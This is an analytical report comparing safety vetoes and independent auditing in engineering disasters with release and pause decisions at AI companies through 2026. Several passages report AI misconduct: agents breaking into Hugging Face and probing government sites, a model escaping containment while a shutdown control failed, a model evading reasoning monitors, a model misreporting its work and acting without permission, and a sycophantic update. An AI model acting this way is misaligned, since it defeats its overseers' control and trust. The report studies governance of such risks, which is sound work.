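The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment of auditors, the source of payment or the repeat measurements. It covered one regulator and mostly small and medium-sized factories, but it is much stronger evidence than an accident inquiry because it chose at random which factories entered the new system. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator added random assignment of auditors to its rules.

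### What separated success from failure

In most of these cases, the person who should have objected depended on somebody who wanted a favourable answer.

| Case | Who should have objected | Who held power over them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol | NASA, its customer | Withdrew its objection within hours |
| Columbia | Safety staff | The shuttle programme, which paid for their work | Largely silent |
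| 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Boeing | 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure |
| Nimrod | QinetiQ | The ministry's project team | Supported reports it had not read |
| Gujarat, old system | Auditors | The factories they audited | Reported 7% of factories over the limit instead of 59% |
| Gujarat, new system | Auditors | A central fund and independent checkers | 80% fewer false reports of compliance |

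The best evidence that this dependence matters comes from Gujarat, where the same auditors behaved differently when it changed. An AI company could reduce the dependence by having its board or an outside fund choose and pay assessors, and by funding the safety officer's staff from outside the product budget.

But independence from the developer is not enough, as QinetiQ's failure shows. The auditors in Gujarat also knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. Assessors of AI systems should face a similar check by a second assessor before release, to catch anyone who has signed without examining the evidence.

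Both shuttle inquiries also showed that the burden of proof matters. An engineer who suspects a danger that nobody has measured will usually lose the argument if she has to prove it. If the product team must instead show that the system is safe, missing data counts against the launch. An approval rule helps with this only if the approver can refuse because the evidence is inadequate. NASA's safety office had to sign off on each Columbia flight, but it could not test the case for flying.

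The evidence also has to reach someone who can act on it. Thiokol's objection stopped two levels below the officials who could have called off Challenger's launch, and the FAA never saw some of what Boeing's certifiers knew. But Griffin heard his officers' objections in 2006 and had to overrule them openly. In Gujarat, honest reports went to a regulator that could shut factories down, and pollution fell. Those reports might have achieved little if only the factories' managers had received them.

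The Gujarat trial is the only experiment among these cases, and it tested auditors. No comparable trial has given some safety officers a veto but not others. The case for a veto rests mainly on inquiries into disasters, and investigators who know the outcome can easily mistake an ordinary disagreement for an obvious warning.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Pollution auditors use agreed measures and legal limits, and a second technician can test the same chimney to check whether the first reported truthfully. Assessors can rerun an AI company's tests too, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Checks like Gujarat's could therefore catch a false test result, but not a bad judgement about what the result means. It would also be impossible to pay assessors a bonus for accuracy if nobody knew the right answer.

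A safety officer at an AI company is often closer to Boisjoly's position than to the auditor's. She may have a few worrying results and a theory about what they mean, but no way to calculate the risk. Who carries the burden of proof therefore matters more in AI than in pollution control, and is harder to settle. If the officer demanded full proof of safety, the company might never release anything.

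AI also has few past accidents to learn from. NASA could inspect the seals from earlier flights, and airline investigators can study decades of crashes. A developer that has released five highly capable models without a catastrophe has learned much less. By the calculation used for the shuttle, five successes are compatible with a risk of up to 45% per release. Those models also differed from one another, so their record is even weaker evidence about the next one. Near misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face provide some of the missing evidence, if companies report them fully. The aviation industry improved partly by investigating crashes that killed a few hundred people each. Waiting for similar lessons from AI could do far more harm if a single failure could kill thousands.

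AI also changes faster than these fields. At one major release every 110 days, an AI company would make about two releases during the Columbia board's seven-month investigation, six or seven during the Gujarat trial, and about 26 during the minimum eight-year term of a director of naval reactors. An AI safety officer has much less time to learn how one system behaves before the next arrives, and her company may change its rules before anyone can tell whether the old ones worked.

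Random assignment would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had many qualified auditors and hundreds of similar factories. There are only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations able to assess them, so a lottery would often pick the assessor the company would have chosen anyway. It would still be possible to pay assessors from a common fund and to check their work.

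Caution is easier for AI companies than it was for NASA because a developer can limit a release to a small group of users, while NASA had to either launch the shuttle or delay it. A safety officer who asks for a limited release is asking for less than the engineers at Thiokol did, so her managers have less reason to resist.

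## What happened at AI companies when safety and release dates conflicted

AI developers have launched products over the objections of their staff, and have also delayed or cancelled launches for safety reasons. Managers usually made these decisions. The main exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose chair testified in 2026 that it had formally requested two delays.

### Uber's self-driving cars

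On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was looking at her phone. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or safety manager, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

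Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, warned executives and lawyers by email that the cars were having too many accidents and that some operators lacked proper training. Amir Efrati reported this in *The Information* in December 2018. Miller could not ground the cars, and the executives who could left them on the road. *The New York Times* reported that the unit was preparing to show its progress to Uber's new chief executive the month after the crash. Nobody has established that this was why testing continued, and the executives had little time to act on the email.

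After the crash, Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months, and in December 2020 it handed the unit to a competitor, Aurora. A safety officer with the power to take the cars off the road might have saved Herzberg's life, but only if the officer had known about the accidents well before Miller wrote his email.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It then acknowledged that some small tests had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

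OpenAI's directors didn't know about the test either. One of them heard about it from an employee after a long board meeting at which Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it, according to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Helen Toner, a director at the time, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she testified that this hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", according to Lopatto's courtroom updates (2026).

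A second dispute concerns a model that OpenAI was preparing in 2023. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted the model from the safety board's review (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). According to the news site Tokenfeed, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. Hagey, who had given a similar account a year earlier, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

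If Murati's account is right, the review went ahead because a senior executive doubted the chief executive and knew whom to ask. A junior manager might have taken the chief executive's word. The episode doesn't show that the model was dangerous or that the board would have blocked it.

Musk's lawyer went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. When he put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Schizer answered on the assumption that this was true, but the allegation conflicts with Murati's account. Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The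 case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety review.

The directors did have one very strong power, to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it in November 2023. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them. After staff threatened to leave and Microsoft intervened, OpenAI rehired him within days. Natasha McCauley, a director who had voted to dismiss him, then resigned. She testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it.

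### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later *The Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet the launch date. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the preparedness team said the week had been long enough to finish the tests, but acknowledged that it wasn't the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

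The Safety Advisory Group could only advise on the launch. Management made the decision, and the board of directors could reverse it. On 21 May 2024, eight days after the launch, OpenAI said that the group reviewed reports on what models could do and made recommendations before deployment. Warren and Trahan cited this statement in a letter to Altman. A review can fit OpenAI's description even if the reviewers have only a few days and everyone knows the launch date.

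In September 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. People the newspaper interviewed said a later analysis suggested that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. In its published assessment, OpenAI rated the danger from persuasion as medium, and its rules permitted release at that level. The hurried tests may have been right, but OpenAI launched the model before its staff could be confident in the results.

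OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clearer example of managers discounting a warning, because the company itself described what happened. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. The model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases.

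### Two delays requested by the committee

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has given the best evidence that someone outside OpenAI's management has used a stop power. In May 2026 testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, he described two occasions when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

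He was under oath and describing events from before that summer's scandals, when OpenAI had less reason to advertise its caution. But he also had an interest in showing that his committee mattered. He did not say which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. A delay could have been a two-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month wait that cost OpenAI a large contract.

Outsiders can't match his account to known delays either. In July 2025, for example, Altman announced that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and would postpone a model whose weights anyone could download. The company released it about three and a half weeks later. The committee may have requested that delay, or managers may have decided on it themselves.

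Kolter's remark about the committee's questions may be more informative than the two formal requests. If a release has to wait while the committee asks for data, the committee has something close to the power to approve releases, whatever the terms of its unpublished contract with the company, though it can use that power only if it knows what to ask about.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

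OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for two months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June, employees responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

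The attack on Hugging Face followed within about a week. OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it used to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

The responders handling the case could have recommended stopping the tests, which didn't require a board vote, but they misjudged the danger. The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since a large company presumably sees many strange events that turn out not to matter. After the server crashed, though, OpenAI had a second warning and had already interrupted the tests. It could have required someone outside the testing team to approve the restart.

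California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over records, which could reveal whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings and whether a launch date influenced the decision to resume. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation that followed probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time, delayed research and the damage to Hugging Face.

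### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI disputes the *Financial Times* report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July. A spokesperson said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate dangers. They disagree only about whether that arrangement still counts as a preparedness team. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, and nobody appears to have lost a job in the change.

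Placing biologists and security specialists closer to the engineers could help them find problems sooner. But specialists can miss a danger that spans two fields, and a specialist inside a larger team may find it harder to object to its plans. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its planned share sale, which doesn't explain how it would make the company's models safer. The change came only weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, when a team with an overview of all the dangers would have been particularly useful.

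### Pauses in training

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, affecting the latest models it intended to release. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. At that rate, a project that spent $100 million on computing for such activity would need about $20 million more for monitoring. The monitoring is a stronger sign of commitment than a two-week pause because OpenAI has to keep paying for it.

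Anthropic had also paused some of its work after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own evaluations, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by September. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand.

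Anthropic did not disclose its pause until 1 September, so for several weeks the public had the impression that only OpenAI had stopped anything. In mid-August, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, and the press contrasted this with OpenAI's slowdown (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). That statement is compatible with Anthropic's own pause, because the company had suspended particular training environments and not all work on a model.

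OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's incident report linked this pause to a separate incident on 20 September, in which a model escaped a restricted training environment and a shutdown control failed. Companies need to test their shutdown controls as well as the rules about who may use them, because a safety officer's order to halt a system is useless if the controls don't work.

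Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Neither company disclosed who had the authority to keep training paused if executives wanted to resume.

### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and suspended any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

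OpenAI never published the original launch date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay lasted or what it cost. The company at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model before its public launch.

The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did (OpenAI).

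But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This makes Astra's good results harder to interpret, because a model that can hide its intentions might also behave well only during tests. OpenAI replied that these failures occurred mainly when testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

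Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that developers need powerful AI to defend against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Delaying Astra would have kept a dangerous tool from attackers, but it would also have prevented defenders from using it. An independent committee could reasonably have approved the release for that reason. But OpenAI's four announcements about Astra and the August pause don't mention the SSC, so the public can't tell whether it did.

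### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest recent example of a company stopping a release came less than four weeks later, on 28 September, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

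Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Associated Press called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of later models instead, which means that version was cancelled. None of these accounts identifies who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, that decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, and there is no sign that the SSC had to intervene.

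OpenAI gave up a finished model within weeks of its planned launch, which must have cost it some revenue and wasted part of the money it had spent on training. The loss was probably smaller than it would have been for a flagship model, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI could use what it had learned in the next version. The faults also mattered commercially, since a business that asks an agent to update its accounts will not want one that lies about having done so. The case therefore shows that researchers' objections can stop a launch, but not that OpenAI would cancel a model that was popular with customers and endangered only other people.

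The same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling confidential information and later of a breach of trust, while they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Korbak said he had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. At least some of the information the researchers were accused of mishandling reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reasons to protect.

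The dismissals don't show that OpenAI punishes people for opposing a launch. But staff who take their concerns to private safety groups may have no legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote in a post Nolan quoted that he knew of no law covering such disclosures.

### Stops at Google and Anthropic

For years, Google held back a chatbot, later known as LaMDA, that its researchers had built and wanted the public to try. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that executives had repeatedly refused to allow this, at least once because the system didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the system's leading researchers left in 2021 to found Character.AI. Under competitive pressure after ChatGPT's success, Google hurried to launch its own chatbot, Bard.

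In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that one Google employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it. Members of Google's AI ethics review team had concluded in an assessment that it wasn't ready. Their manager, Jen Gennai, changed the assessment, according to Bloomberg's sources. Gennai said she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch.

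On either account, the reviewers could advise but couldn't stop the launch. Google was cautious while it had little to lose by waiting, and became less cautious when a rival took the lead. But Google may also have decided that it had been too cautious, since a chatbot that is often wrong is far less dangerous than a model that can design a weapon.

Anthropic made a similar choice about its first model. It trained Claude in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its founders controlled the company when they made that decision, so nobody had to overrule them. The wait may have been very expensive, because OpenAI became the best-known name in the market. In 2026, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 posed too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly without its safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

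However, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time the institute couldn't test an Anthropic model before release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). That doesn't mean the model was unsafe, and other outsiders may have tested it.

### Who made each decision

The table separates people who raised an objection from those who settled it. "Management" includes cases where the company announced a decision without naming who made it.

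| Episode | Who raised the problem | Who settled it | Result | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars, 2018 | A manager in the unit | Executives | Testing continued | A death and a nine-month suspension |
| Early GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nobody before the test | Microsoft | No safety board review | None published |
| Model review at OpenAI, 2023 | Murati | Murati | The review went ahead, by her account | None published |
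| Bard, 2023 | Google's ethics reviewers | Senior leaders | Limited launch | None published |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Employees, about the short testing time | OpenAI's management | Launch on schedule | Exhausted staff |
| Two OpenAI delays before May 2026 | SSC | SSC, with the company's cooperation | Delayed models | None published |
| Tests before the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI staff | Staff responding to the warnings | Tests continued or resumed | $4–15 million in computing for the investigation |
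| Training pauses, 2026 | Staff and outsiders, after incidents | Management at OpenAI and Anthropic | Pauses of weeks | "Great cost" at OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's evaluators | Management | Later, restricted launch | None published |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Management | Cancelled | None published |

Kolter's two delays are the only entries in which people outside management are known to have stopped a model's release, but the company agreed both times. No published case shows what happens when a chief executive insists on a launch and a safety officer or committee refuses.

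### Hidden stops and outside pressure

A company has little reason to publicise that it stopped a release. Customers might think its next model is dangerous, competitors would learn about its schedule, and investors might worry about revenue. The two delays Kolter described became public because a billionaire sued OpenAI, and Anthropic's pause stayed private for weeks. Developers have probably stopped more releases than the public knows about, especially when a safety team asked for a small change and got it.

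Failures can stay hidden too. Employees who lose an argument about a launch often can't discuss it without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and if nothing goes wrong, nobody investigates. The known cases therefore overrepresent disasters, lawsuits and decisions that companies were happy to announce, which makes them a poor guide to how often safety staff win.

An announced stop can also be good publicity. Nolan observed that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares and competing to appear careful, while trying not to lose customers to a more capable rival. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses.

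Politicians were also applying pressure. TechSpot (2026) raised the question of how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI's slowdown. Sanders posted the threat on 10 August, after OpenAI's first pause had begun in July, so it could have influenced the company's decisions to announce and extend the slowdown, but not its decision to start it.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three days after its second training pause and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump. Some lawmakers in Washington wanted companies to slow down, while Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

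Sometimes the government caused the delay. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners after pressure from the Trump administration. It released the model to the public in July, after officials gave what the company called a green light (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic briefly disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of new US export controls. Neither case provides much evidence about the companies' own safety officers.

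Stopping a launch is better evidence that a company is careful when it happens in a quiet year than after a scandal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer delays 20 of every 100 launches whatever the public mood, while a developer that cares only about its reputation delays 2 per 100 in a quiet year and 15 per 100 after a scandal. Someone who thought both kinds equally likely should be about 91% confident that a developer is careful after it delays a launch in a quiet year, but only 57% confident after a delay during a scandal. For the same reason, Kolter's earlier delays could be better evidence than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it would help to know what those delays were.

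### Two readings of these cases

On an optimistic reading, developers are learning to stop for safety reasons. In 2024 OpenAI compressed its tests into a week to meet a launch date, but in 2026 it gave up a launch because researchers disliked the results. It also accepted permanently higher monitoring costs, restricted access to Astra's most dangerous abilities, and let a committee delay models without resisting. Anthropic suspended training and did not immediately take credit for it, which makes publicity an unlikely motive.

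An optimist has to explain two decisions at OpenAI. Staff resumed testing in July after two months of warnings, and the company released its first Critical model before updating the framework that was supposed to govern such models, at a time when its monitors had become less reliable. Better procedures since the break-in may explain the first decision. The second is harder to explain unless the SSC or another independent reviewer examined the new safeguards and found them adequate.

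Sceptics think that companies stop only when they would lose little by stopping, when customers would notice the fault, or when outsiders are already angry. The Uber and Google cases fit this view, as does much of OpenAI's behaviour after July. So does OpenAI's quick return to work. It released Astra less than a month after warning that the model might be Critical.

But a sceptic has to explain Kolter's sworn testimony about delays before the scandals, and Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022, when few people outside the industry were paying attention. A stop that follows public criticism is also not necessarily insincere. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in gives politicians a reason to complain, but it also gives the company new evidence about its models, and it would be unreasonable for the company to ignore that evidence just to prove its independence from politicians.

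Managers made almost all the known decisions, so the sceptical reading describes who holds power slightly better. But those managers have recently accepted delays that would have seemed unlikely in 2024, so the optimistic reading better describes how they now behave. OpenAI could help settle the disagreement by publishing when the SSC's two delays happened, how long they lasted and why, leaving out any technical details that might help an attacker. If either delay held up a major launch for weeks against management's initial wishes, it would be the first known case of an independent body at a frontier developer using a safety veto as intended.
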